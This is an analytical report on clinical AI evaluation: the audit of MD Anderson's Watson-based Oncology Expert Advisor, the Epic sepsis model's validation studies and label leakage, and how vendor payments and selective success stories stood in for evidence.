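She rejected the finding that the hospital had paid invoices whether or not it received the services. She said the team had reviewed the deliverables before paying, but that they "weren't exactly identical" to what the contract had described 18 months earlier, as one would expect in an innovation project. William McRaven, the UT System's chancellor, agreed that changing goals had often made the original contracts moot, but wrote that the incomplete records made it "impossible to determine whether or not the revised milestones were met".

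Chin may well be right that the work was delivered, but the hospital could not show this from its own files and had to rely on the word of the person who had ordered the work. Research contracts can allow for changing goals if both sides write down each new milestone and check the invoice against it. Without that record, the client has little basis for saying that the contractor missed a target.

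### Research project or IT project

Chin considered the Advisor a research project and did not follow MD Anderson's rules for developing and approving IT systems. "It's an experiment," she told Xconomy. She also said that the hospital's chief information officer, deputy chief information officer and chief technology officer had all taken part in weekly meetings and should have raised any objection there. In her written reply to the auditors, she argued that the IT leaders had silently agreed with her by not asking her to follow their policies. She also wrote that the auditors' dismissal of her expert opinion "calls into question the objectivity of your findings".

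Her position has some merit. The hospital's rules were ambiguous about when the IT department had to be involved, according to Ars Technica. An approval process designed for finished software can also be a poor fit for an experiment. But the auditors concluded that the IT department should have overseen the work because the project relied on IT staff. The hospital's plans also went well beyond an experiment. By February 2014 it intended to take the Advisor to other practices and eventually to its whole network.

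The argument that the IT managers consented because they stayed silent is even weaker. Perhaps they had no objection, and there is no evidence that anybody was told to keep quiet. But Chin is married to DePinho, who as president had recommended the project to the Regents. An IT manager who wanted to stop it would have had to challenge the president's wife over something the president publicly supported, and could have suffered badly for it.

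In 2016 MD Anderson replaced ClinicStation, its old electronic health record, with Epic's system. Nobody adapted the Advisor to read the new records, probably because the project lacked IT oversight. The oncology staff told the auditors that internal testing could not resume until somebody connected the Advisor to the new records and updated its drug protocols and clinical trial data.

The switch should not have surprised anyone, because the item directly above Watson's in the 2013 consent agenda was a contract to support ClinicStation while the hospital looked for a commercial replacement. The Regents could therefore see on adjacent pages that MD Anderson was paying IBM to build software that depended on patient records and was planning to change the system that held them. An IT review would have been the natural place to ask who would rebuild Watson's connection to the records and what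 it would cost. Chin left MD Anderson in April 2015, before the change, so she is not the only person responsible for this failure.

### What the donations did

Donations made the project easier to approve. The Malaysian businessman Jho Low gave it $50 million, his largest gift at the time, according to Malay Mail (2015). An interview with Low on SBS described the aim as turning the computer from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* into "a cancer expert for the masses".

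An ordinary IT project competes for the hospital's budget, so the departments that would lose out have a reason to question it. But a hospital may spend a restricted gift only on the donor's chosen purpose, so canceling the project gives no other department the money and may disappoint the donor. The $15 million that the Regents approved in 2014 was to come entirely from restricted gifts, so they may have felt they were risking little of the university's own money.

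The hospital still took a financial risk. The 2013 request listed both patient income and gifts as sources of funds. MD Anderson also spent donations before they arrived, which left the project with a deficit of $11.59 million. It is unclear how much of Low's $50 million the hospital received, or whether his gift was among the late ones. Dinsmore suggests in *More Trainwreck Thoughts* that the pledge gave the team "false assurance" that it didn't need to worry about budget approvals. This is a critic's guess, made without testimony from the team, but it fits the deficit well.

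### Whether the software worked

The auditors reviewed only purchasing and compliance, and warned readers not to take their results as "an opinion on the scientific basis or functional capabilities" of the system. An outside consultant was reviewing those questions separately.

The auditors repeated one result from medical oncology staff, who told them that internal tests of the lung cancer version had "achieved an accuracy of prediction near 90 percent". IBM cited the same figure as agreement with experts. If the tests measured agreement, they have the same weakness as the concordance studies of Watson for Oncology. The meaning of the figure also depends on the number of cases and the choice of experts, and neither came with it.

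IBM called the project a success and told Forbes that the Advisor "likely could have been deployed" if MD Anderson had chosen to go ahead. This is hard to reconcile with IBM's agreement that the system was not ready for clinical use. Perhaps IBM meant that more work could have made it ready, which would be a much weaker claim. Chin also called the Advisor a technical success that "can deliver what we designed it to do".

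Accounts differ on why the project stopped. DePinho told employees that the hospital had paused it to develop "a more mature commercialization plan". MD Anderson said publicly that it wanted to seek competitive bids, with IBM free to bid again, and to see how far the industry had progressed. According to Ars Technica, IBM withdrew after the project stalled several times. DePinho resigned within weeks of the audit's publication. CIO attributed his resignation to the fallout from the project, though Ars Technica describes several other controversies during his and Chin's years at the hospital.

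The Regents funded outside pilots in 2014, but they never took place. According to Dinsmore, Chin told the auditors that potential partners had shown "a lack of engagement or interest", and that compliance and security reviews of the cloud database had taken time. These explanations could both be true, since one hospital may have declined while another got stuck in the review, but Dinsmore thinks they conflict because a hospital with no interest would never have reached a security review. A lack of interest would be a serious problem for a product whose whole purpose was to help doctors elsewhere, and MD Anderson could have asked those doctors whether they wanted it before spending most of the money.

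### A bypassed process

The evidence against the MD Anderson project differs from the evidence against Watson for Oncology, though commentators often mention them together as examples of Watson failing at cancer care. Norden's slides, which circulated among the managers responsible for Watson for Oncology, recorded unsafe recommendations from a product that hospitals were already using. At MD Anderson, the auditors documented missing justifications, an unauthorised signature, payments without proof of delivery and a project outside IT governance. None of these findings shows that the software was dangerous, and no document or witness has shown that anyone at MD Anderson had such evidence and hid it. The test result that the auditors repeated was favourable and came from the hospital's own staff.

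A serious fault in the Advisor could have gone unrecorded, because the project stayed outside the usual reviews and fewer people had the job of looking for faults. But MD Anderson never moved the Advisor from testing into routine care, so the known damage was to the hospital's finances and reputation.

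## Why did Epic's sepsis model do worse in hospitals than its maker reported?

Epic's sepsis model spread much further than MD Anderson's Advisor. Hundreds of US hospitals switched it on, and Epic's records software covers 54% of US patients, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Epic reported that the model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on their own hospital's patients and got 0.63. The gap seems to come mostly from what each side counted as sepsis and whether it counted a high score as a prediction after a doctor had started treatment.

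### How version 1 calculates a score

Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression, a fairly simple kind of model. The software multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a sum *s*, and turns the sum into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The penalty is used only during development, to shrink the weights so that chance patterns in the data have less influence. Hospitals see the probability as a score from 0 to 100. At Michigan the software recalculated it every 15 minutes.

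Epic's developers used records of about 405,000 patient encounters (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The records came from three health systems and dated from 2013 to 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the company had studied hundreds of variables and kept 50, including vital signs, laboratory results, earlier hospital stays and medication orders. The inputs included antibiotics.

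Hospitals had version 1 by mid-2017 at the latest, though sources disagree about when it came out. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reports that UCHealth, a hospital group in Colorado, licensed the model in 2017 and had it running on 15 wards and intensive care units from June 1 of that year. Epic must have developed it earlier still. In a statement copied in the AI Incident Database, the company said that Sepsis-3, the international definition from 2016, "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model". *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives 2018 for version 1, which may be the year of a wider release.

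### How a late alarm earns credit

Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis cases in its development data. Hospitals assign these codes after a patient leaves, and a patient is likely to get one for sepsis only if somebody recognised the disease. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, also objected that Epic set the time of onset at the point when clinicians intervened. A model built this way learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have noticed, at about the time they notice it.

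Antibiotic orders make this much easier. Take an invented patient at a hospital that alerts on scores of 6 or more:

1. At 8:00 the patient has a fever and a fast pulse, and the score is 3.
2. At 9:00 a doctor suspects an infection and orders blood cultures, a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen) and antibiotics.
3. At 9:15 the software recalculates. Suppose an antibiotic order adds 1.1 to the sum, which triples the odds. The score goes from 3 to between 8 and 9, and the alert fires.
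4. At 9:55 a laboratory result shows that the kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the formal criteria for sepsis.
5. After discharge, the hospital bills for sepsis.

Anyone testing the model on old records will count this as a success, because the model crossed the threshold 40 minutes before onset. But the doctor had already ordered antibiotics when the alert arrived. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the outcome (here, the doctor's suspicion) has leaked into the inputs. The weight on antibiotics is statistically sound, since patients with antibiotic orders are more likely to end up with a sepsis code, but a prediction based on the order is useless to the doctor who wrote it.

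By February 2019, Bennett and colleagues had found evidence of this problem. They tested version 1 on 8,206 hospitalisations at five UCHealth hospitals, using billing codes to identify sepsis. The AUROC was 0.73, a little below Epic's range but well above the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score. The model reached its alert threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. Bennett and colleagues thought the delay might be partly because the model did not run in emergency departments, where many patients with sepsis first arrive. One of the nine authors worked for Epic, so at least one person at the company knew of the result more than two years before the Michigan study.

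### What the Michigan researchers found

The 2021 study covered 27,697 patients and their 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a hospitalisation as involving sepsis if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or had a sepsis billing code and signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%, involved sepsis. They then checked whether the score had reached 6, the hospital's threshold, before onset.

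| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) and missed the other two-thirds. It flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis (a positive predictive value of 12%), so there were about seven false alarms for every true one. That ratio is based on only one alert per hospitalisation. If staff reassessed the patient every time the score was high, they would need 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation.

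The researchers also compared the model with the doctors. Of the 843 patients it flagged correctly, 660 got antibiotics in time anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183, who were 7% of all the patients with sepsis. (Jercich's article wrongly gives this as 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed.) The hospital would have had to respond to 38 alerts to reach each of these 183 patients.

### Removing the doctors' suspicion from the test

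In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested directly for label leakage. They calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They used each patient's highest score up to a cutoff, and changed the cutoff each time.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
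| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC in the first row is higher than Epic's own figures, and the one in the second is close to the 2021 result. Both rows use the same model, hospital and definition of sepsis, and differ only in timing. That difference changes the AUROC by 0.25, more than the gap between 0.63 and the top of Epic's range.

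In the third row, the model does no better than picking patients at random, because its PPV of 5% is about the same as the share of all hospitalisations that involved sepsis. This row matters for most patients because in 85% of the sepsis cases a clinician had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

Leakage explains only part of that fall. Any model will struggle early in a stay, when there is less information about the patient. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this rough comparison, more than half of the drop in Epic's AUROC comes from predicting earlier in the stay, and the rest from version 1's reliance on doctors' orders.

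The third row is also a harsh test because an alert that comes after a lactate test but before the antibiotics could still be useful. The lactate test can be a precaution, and a national quality measure gives US hospitals a reason to act early. When Kamran and colleagues excluded only the scores after the first antibiotic or fluid order, the AUROC was still very poor, at 0.55.

The study's method may also have put the model at a slight disadvantage. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and had many more chances to receive a high score. That could lower the AUROC, but hospital staff would also have had to deal with those extra false alarms.

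### Other hospitals

Michigan Medicine treats unusually sick patients, so its results might not apply elsewhere. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study by Patrick Lyons and colleagues of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at the hospitals that most need a good alarm, those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. This is probably because many very sick patients have a fast pulse and abnormal blood tests without having sepsis.

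Emergency departments have a wider mix of patients, which should make it easier to pick out those with sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023, and the alert appeared in 7,183 of them. Over the whole hospital stay, it appeared for 41% of the patients with sepsis, and 31% of alerts were for patients who had sepsis at some point. But in half of those cases the alert came after onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes. For sepsis within six hours of the alert, the paper reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. Both figures may be too low, because the paper gives the number of such patients as 550 in one place and 1,126 in another.

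### Epic's objections

Epic first responded to the Michigan study by saying the researchers had "picked a low threshold value", according to Jercich. The company said this value suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. The study's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic itself recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered sensitivity below 33%, and it would not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

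A higher threshold also delays the alert. EHRIntelligence reports that in another study of version 1, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the thresholds of 8 to 10.

Epic also said that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital does before real use. The same answer applies if tuning means choosing a threshold, but if it means refitting the weights to local patients, the objection is a good one, and the later results for version 2 partly support it. However, in 2022, STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* described Epic's new advice to train the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use as "a major shift", so it is hard to blame the Michigan researchers for omitting a step that Epic had not yet made standard. An Epic spokesperson did say that customers could already tailor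 the first model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

The argument about definitions is stronger, and Singh largely accepted it. He told the university that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition "based on billing codes alone is imprecise" and not the one that matters to patients. Researchers who used billing codes got results nearer to Epic's. At UCHealth the AUROC was 0.73, and a study from Prisma Health in South Carolina reported 0.83. So Epic probably reported its figures accurately. But those figures measured how well the model predicted billing codes, and a hospital buying an early warning system would reasonably have taken them to show how well it gave early warning of sepsis.

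Epic also cited the 183 patients, saying that in real use the model "would likely have identified" people whom staff might otherwise have missed. This is a fair point, since a tool that catches a few overlooked cases can be worth having even if its overall accuracy is bad. But late antibiotics do not prove that staff had missed the illness, because a doctor can suspect sepsis and the pharmacy can still be slow. The study also could not show whether a nurse facing 37 other alerts would have acted on the right one.

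### The evidence that it helped

The best evidence in Epic's favour is a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care, either alone or with a sepsis flag in the record and a message to the department's pharmacist. The second group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for usual care alone, and spent a median of 24.1 of 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Overall use of antibiotics and fluids did not rise.

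This benefit is real, whatever the accuracy studies found. A mediocre alert may still speed up treatment if it goes to someone with the time and authority to act. But the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the model, because every patient with the flag also had a pharmacist on the case. The hospital could have tested this by adding a third group whose pharmacist was alerted by a simpler trigger.

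Barey told Siwicki that the trial was an example of "people, process and technology working in concert", which seems right. She also said that patients had "lived longer", which goes beyond the published result, because the trial measured survival and time out of hospital together. She added that the trial had ended early because the approach worked so well, but trials that stop early on good results tend to overestimate the benefit. Kamran and colleagues cite a different study in which version 1 did not speed up antibiotics.

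After the Michigan study came out, Epic also cited Prisma Health, where use of the model on 11,500 patients was associated with a 4% reduction in mortality, according to Healthcare Innovation. Prisma's later paper compared sepsis deaths before and after the hospital introduced the alert and found that the odds of dying were 44% lower afterward. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) doubt this result because the study identified patients by billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis leads staff to notice and record milder cases.

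Recording more mild cases can lower the measured death rate substantially. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with recorded sepsis die before the campaign. Afterwards, staff record a similar 100 patients, 20 of whom die, plus 50 mild cases, in which one patient dies. Mortality falls from 20% to 14%, though no lives have been saved. The Prisma figures may reflect some real improvement, but a before-and-after study of this kind can't separate it from the change in recording.

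Barey listed other results that customers had reported to Epic, including a 20.6% drop in sepsis mortality and 21% faster antibiotics. She named no hospital for these figures and described no comparison group, so they are weak evidence. Her comparison of the model with SIRS, an older checklist of temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells, is more useful. Epic found that the model identified about 10% more septic patients than SIRS and alerted on 27% fewer patients overall. Version 1 might therefore have helped a hospital that already used SIRS alerts, as it seemed to help UCHealth, which compared the model with its own warning score.

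### The 2022 redesign

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 instead of by billing codes, and hospitals can now retrain it on their own patients. Sepsis-3 came out too late for Epic to use in version 1, but hospitals then ran that version for more than five years before Epic released version 2.

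Under Sepsis-3, the label still depends partly on what doctors do. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if clinicians took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, so septic patients whom nobody treated were still missed.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 in live use on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had already retrained the model locally. For the comparison, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

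| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Median stay, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 0.07 and 0.14. Version 2 also performed much better when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. Epic's own figures for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found, so the gap between its claims and hospitals' results has mostly closed.

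Michigan's PPV of 13% follows from the other numbers in its column. Of every 10,000 encounters there, 410 involve sepsis, and at a sensitivity of 0.60 the model flags 246 of them. At a specificity of 0.83, it also raises false alarms for 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630. So 246 of about 1,876 flagged patients have sepsis, which is 13%. For half the flagged patients to have sepsis, the model would need a specificity above 97% at the same sensitivity.

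The sensitivity of 60% also slightly overstates the model's performance. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42%. Some of these patients were probably so ill on arrival that no one needed an alert, but hospitals should know that the software does not help them.

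The highest AUROCs come from the two systems where the typical visit lasted about five hours. Many of those patients went home from the emergency department, and they are fairly easy to rank below someone with sepsis. A silent run at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, shows the size of this effect. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 local encounters, then recorded its scores for 198,494 more in 2024. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

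They repeated the test with two other definitions in common use.

| Definition | Cases | AUROC | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3, used in research and to train the model | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1, used by Medicare for quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event, used by the CDC for surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

One definition counts more than twice as many sepsis cases as another among the same patients in the same months. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, partly because it counts so few people as septic. A vendor could truthfully report whichever result looked best. At a threshold of 9, which the researchers chose as the best balance for Sepsis-3, the model flagged 21% of all encounters and gave a median warning of 3.4 hours.

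Under Sepsis-3, version 2 did not lose accuracy when Dutta and colleagues removed scores from after antibiotics or blood cultures. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That drop is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that removing scores from after treatment began does not reduce accuracy, though 0.75 is still far better than version 1's 0.47 at Michigan.

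All these figures use only each patient's highest score, but a nurse sees a stream of scores over hours or days. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two views in a silent run of version 2 at three hospitals near Boston, without local retraining. Judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. Judged hour by hour on whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

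Hospitals often silence an alert for some hours after it fires, to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53. A false alarm early in the stay can silence the warning just before the patient becomes septic. Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend silencing because there are so many alerts without it. Both may be right, and a hospital would have to test its own settings to find out. Neither study measured whether version 2 saves lives.

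Many hospitals have not moved to version 2. Epic reported in May 2025 that 125 health care organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August 2025, the latest count available, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2, and more than 100 organisations still ran version 1. The Houston hospitals had turned on version 1 across their system on December 4, 2022, about a month after version 2 came out and almost 18 months after the Michigan study.

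## How did payments and reference customers take the place of evidence?

A hospital deciding in 2018 whether to switch on Epic's sepsis model had almost no published tests to consult, but it knew that the model was free and that other hospitals were using it. Through its Honor Roll programme, Epic also paid customers for adopting its recommended features, and by 2021 the programme required a sepsis prediction model.

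### How Epic's Honor Roll works

Epic's Honor Roll was originally called the Good Maintenance Discount, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *When Judy Faulkner heard*. Faulkner, Epic's founder and chief executive, came up with it after a customer who wanted lower costs told her she wasn't thinking hard enough. The discount was for customers who trained their users, installed upgrades quickly and kept their hardware running efficiently.

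Epic grades each participating hospital by how many of eight categories of requirements it meets: ease of use for doctors and nurses, data and analytics, finance, exchange of health information, infrastructure, patient experience, population health, and staying current. Meeting five or six earns cum laude, seven magna cum laude, and all eight summa cum laude. Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026) lists 70 health systems on the 2026 roll, 12 of them with the top grade.

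Epic then pays a grant. In 2018 Michigan Medicine received its grant as a credit against future Epic invoices, according to the University of Michigan's *Michigan Medicine awarded $440,000 for health IT contributions*. Some later grant amounts are also public, including those in *64 health systems make Epic's 2025 Honor Roll* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025).

| Health system | Year | Grade | Grant |
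| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan Medicine | 2018 | Magna cum laude | $440,000 |
| NYC Health + Hospitals | 2025 | Cum laude | $748,000 |
| TidalHealth, Maryland | 2025 | Cum laude | $261,000 |
| SUNY Upstate, New York | 2025 | Cum laude | $185,000 |
| FMOL Health, Louisiana | 2026 | Summa cum laude | $755,000 |
| Temple Health, Philadelphia | 2026 | Cum laude | $418,000 |

The three grants from 2025 went to hospitals with the same grade, yet the largest was four times the smallest. The amount probably depends on how much the hospital pays Epic, but the formula isn't public.

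In July 2021, a month after the Michigan study of the sepsis model, STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. According to Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the investigation, *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, hospitals could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year by adopting the algorithms and making other technical upgrades. Employees of several large health systems told STAT that the sepsis model routinely missed sepsis and often raised false alarms. Some hospitals said it had helped patients, but only after at least a year of refining it.

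Epic replied that it didn't charge for the sepsis model and that the Honor Roll was voluntary. It confirmed that participants had to have a sepsis prediction model, and said this was because sepsis is the leading cause of death in hospitals. But a hospital could use another vendor's model or build its own.

Formally, this answers the charge that Epic paid hospitals to choose its model over a rival's. In practice, a hospital would have had to buy or build an alternative and connect it to Epic's records, whereas Epic's model was free and already ran inside them. A more basic weakness was that the rule, as Epic described it, required hospitals to implement a model but did not mention testing one. A hospital could therefore qualify by switching on a poor model without ever checking it, but if it tested the model and switched it off, it would have had to find a replacement or risk its grant.

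According to Becker's, Epic's payments to hospitals rewarded a package of algorithms and upgrades, and nobody has published how much of the money depended on the sepsis model. Some retellings go further than this evidence. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Transparency*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, tells students that Epic paid hospitals up to $1 million each to adopt the sepsis model. Michigan Medicine's notice about its $440,000 credit does not mention sepsis and describes work to involve patients in their care and make the software easier for clinicians to use. The credit did not stop the university's researchers from publishing the most damaging test of the model three years later.

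The programme has a sensible purpose. In the podcast episode *Epic's Honor Roll*, Russell calls it "ingenious". He argues that hospital leaders put off data-centre maintenance, and that the threat of losing a large discount pushes them to do it. When he became chief information officer of a 16-hospital system, about three-quarters of its data centre was at the end of its life.

The same threat makes it hard for hospitals to leave. Russell had heard that a medium-sized hospital system might lose half a million dollars or more. He described struggling hospitals that had to weigh the discount against cuts to patient care. A data scientist who wanted to turn off a required sepsis model would presumably face the same budget argument.

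None of Epic's eight headings for 2026 mentions AI. A prediction model could still count under the headings for data and analytics or staying current, but Epic does not appear to publish the detailed requirements. It is also unclear whether the 2021 sepsis rule still applies.

Epic runs a second scheme, Gold Stars, which comes with no grant. It scores customers on how many relevant Epic features they have set up and how fully their staff use them. At Epic's meeting in August 2026, Faulkner said that customers with more stars do better financially, but cautioned that Epic could not say the stars were the cause. She was right to be careful, because richer hospitals can afford to set up more features.

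### Who gets to be a reference

A reference customer is a hospital whose name, results or testimony a vendor uses to persuade other buyers. The vendor may take prospective buyers to the hospital to watch the product in use, or give them the phone number of a doctor who likes it. It may quote the hospital's executives in a press release or publish the hospital's own figures, as IBM did with studies that Watson's customers had helped to write. The crudest method is to announce an adoption count, the number of hospitals that use the product.

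The vendor chooses the reference customers, and this can mislead a buyer even when everyone involved is honest. If 70 of a vendor's 100 customers regret their purchase, a buyer who phones the three hospitals on the vendor's list will still hear three good opinions. Those hospitals also have reasons to praise the product. The executive who takes the call may have chosen it, and the hospital may have advertised it to patients.

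The number of hospitals using a model is evidence of its quality only if those hospitals judged the quality for themselves. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told STAT that Epic would "crow" about its adoption rates, and that those rates meant something different if Epic was in effect paying for them. Suppose 300 hospitals use a model, but only ten tested it first. The other 290 switched it on because it was free, because it counted towards a grant or because the first ten had it. The figure of 300 then reflects only ten tests, and the buyer doesn't know their results.

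A buyer who hears only one published success figure cannot tell whether it measures a drop in percentage points, a relative drop or a drop in odds. After STAT's story, Epic's spokesperson told Becker's that sepsis mortality at Prisma Health had fallen by 22% and that Yale had found a 7% cut in sepsis deaths. Epic had also cited a 4% reduction at Prisma, and Prisma's later paper reported 44% lower odds of dying. The 4% and the 22% could be the same result. If mortality fell from 18% to 14%, it fell by 4 percentage points, or 22% of the starting rate. Those two rates alone would give 26% lower odds, so they cannot account for the 44%.

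Many success figures begin as award entries. HIMSS, an association for health information technology, gives the Davies Award to hospitals that use technology to improve care, and the hospitals write their own case studies. Ochsner, a health system in New Orleans, submitted one that credited its 2023 sepsis results to a collaborative approach combined with Epic's sepsis model and virtual nursing support (Ochsner, 2024). The improvements may be real, but extra nursing support could help septic patients without any model, and the case study can't separate the model's effect from that of the nursing.

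### Thirty lives in Kansas City

Epic collects figures of this kind in a brochure called *Benefits Achieved by the Epic Community*, which cites Davies Award summaries for many of them. According to the sepsis entry, after Saint Luke's Health System in Kansas City implemented Epic's sepsis model, the time from order to antibiotic fell by 32% and the "sepsis mortality index" fell by 16%, "saving 30 lives in one year". The entry cites a page on Epic's own website for customer stories.

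The 32% is an odd measure of a prediction model. A sepsis alert is supposed to make a doctor suspect sepsis sooner, but the time from order to antibiotic starts only after the doctor has suspected it and ordered the drug. That time depends mostly on the pharmacy and the nurses. The alert may have made them hurry, but a hospital could get the same result by keeping the antibiotics on the ward.

The mortality index has a different weakness. Such an index usually divides the number of deaths by the number expected given how ill the patients were. It falls if fewer patients die, but it also falls if staff record more of each patient's illnesses, because that raises the expected number. According to the same brochure, another customer, Mercy Health, raised its recorded severity of illness by 9.5% through "improved capture" of patients' health, which brought in $65 million of additional revenue.

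Saint Luke's also raised its compliance with Medicare's sepsis bundle, a checklist of tests and treatments, by 48%. The brochure gives no comparison group.

The result could be luck. If the 30 lives saved are the same as the 16% drop in deaths, deaths fell from about 188 to 158. If nothing had changed and the hospital could expect about 173 deaths in either year, chance alone would produce a fall of 30 or more about one time in 18. Those odds would be fairly persuasive if Saint Luke's were the only hospital with the model, but Epic had hundreds to choose from.

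### A useless alert in 100 hospitals

Suppose 100 hospitals switch on an alert that has no effect. Each hospital treats 200 patients with sepsis in the year before and another 200 in the year after, and every patient has a 20% chance of dying. A hospital will average 40 deaths a year, but the number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 5.7. Because both years' counts vary, the change between them has a larger standard deviation of √(32 + 32), or 8 deaths.

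| Change in deaths | Hospitals, on average | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 16 fewer | 2 or 3 | 48 to 32, a fall of 33% |
| 10 to 15 fewer | 9 | 46 to 34, a fall of 26% |
| Within 9 either way | 76 or 77 | 41 to 38, a fall of 7% |
| 10 to 15 more | 9 | 34 to 46, a rise of 35% |
| At least 16 more | 2 or 3 | 32 to 48, a rise of 50% |

About a dozen hospitals will see at least ten fewer deaths after switching on the alert. The luckiest will typically see about 20 fewer, from 50 to 30, for instance, and can report that the alert cut sepsis deaths by 40%. These dozen hospitals will reply when the vendor's marketing staff ask for success stories. Another dozen will see equally large rises, but they will probably blame a bad winter, and the vendor won't invite them to speak at its conference. The vendor ends up with a brochure of twelve true and impressive results.

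Anyone who had all 100 results could quickly see that the average change across the hospitals was close to zero, with a standard error of only 0.8 deaths. The brochure misleads because it leaves out the other 88 results.

A useless product would probably look better in real life than in this example. Hospitals often buy a sepsis alert because they have just had a bad year. If a hospital in the example had 50 deaths instead of 40, mostly through bad luck, it would still expect 40 the next year, and the alert would get credit for the 20% fall. Chance also causes larger percentage changes at small hospitals. With 50 sepsis patients a year instead of 200, each hospital would expect ten deaths, and about 19 of the 100 would see at least four fewer than the year before.

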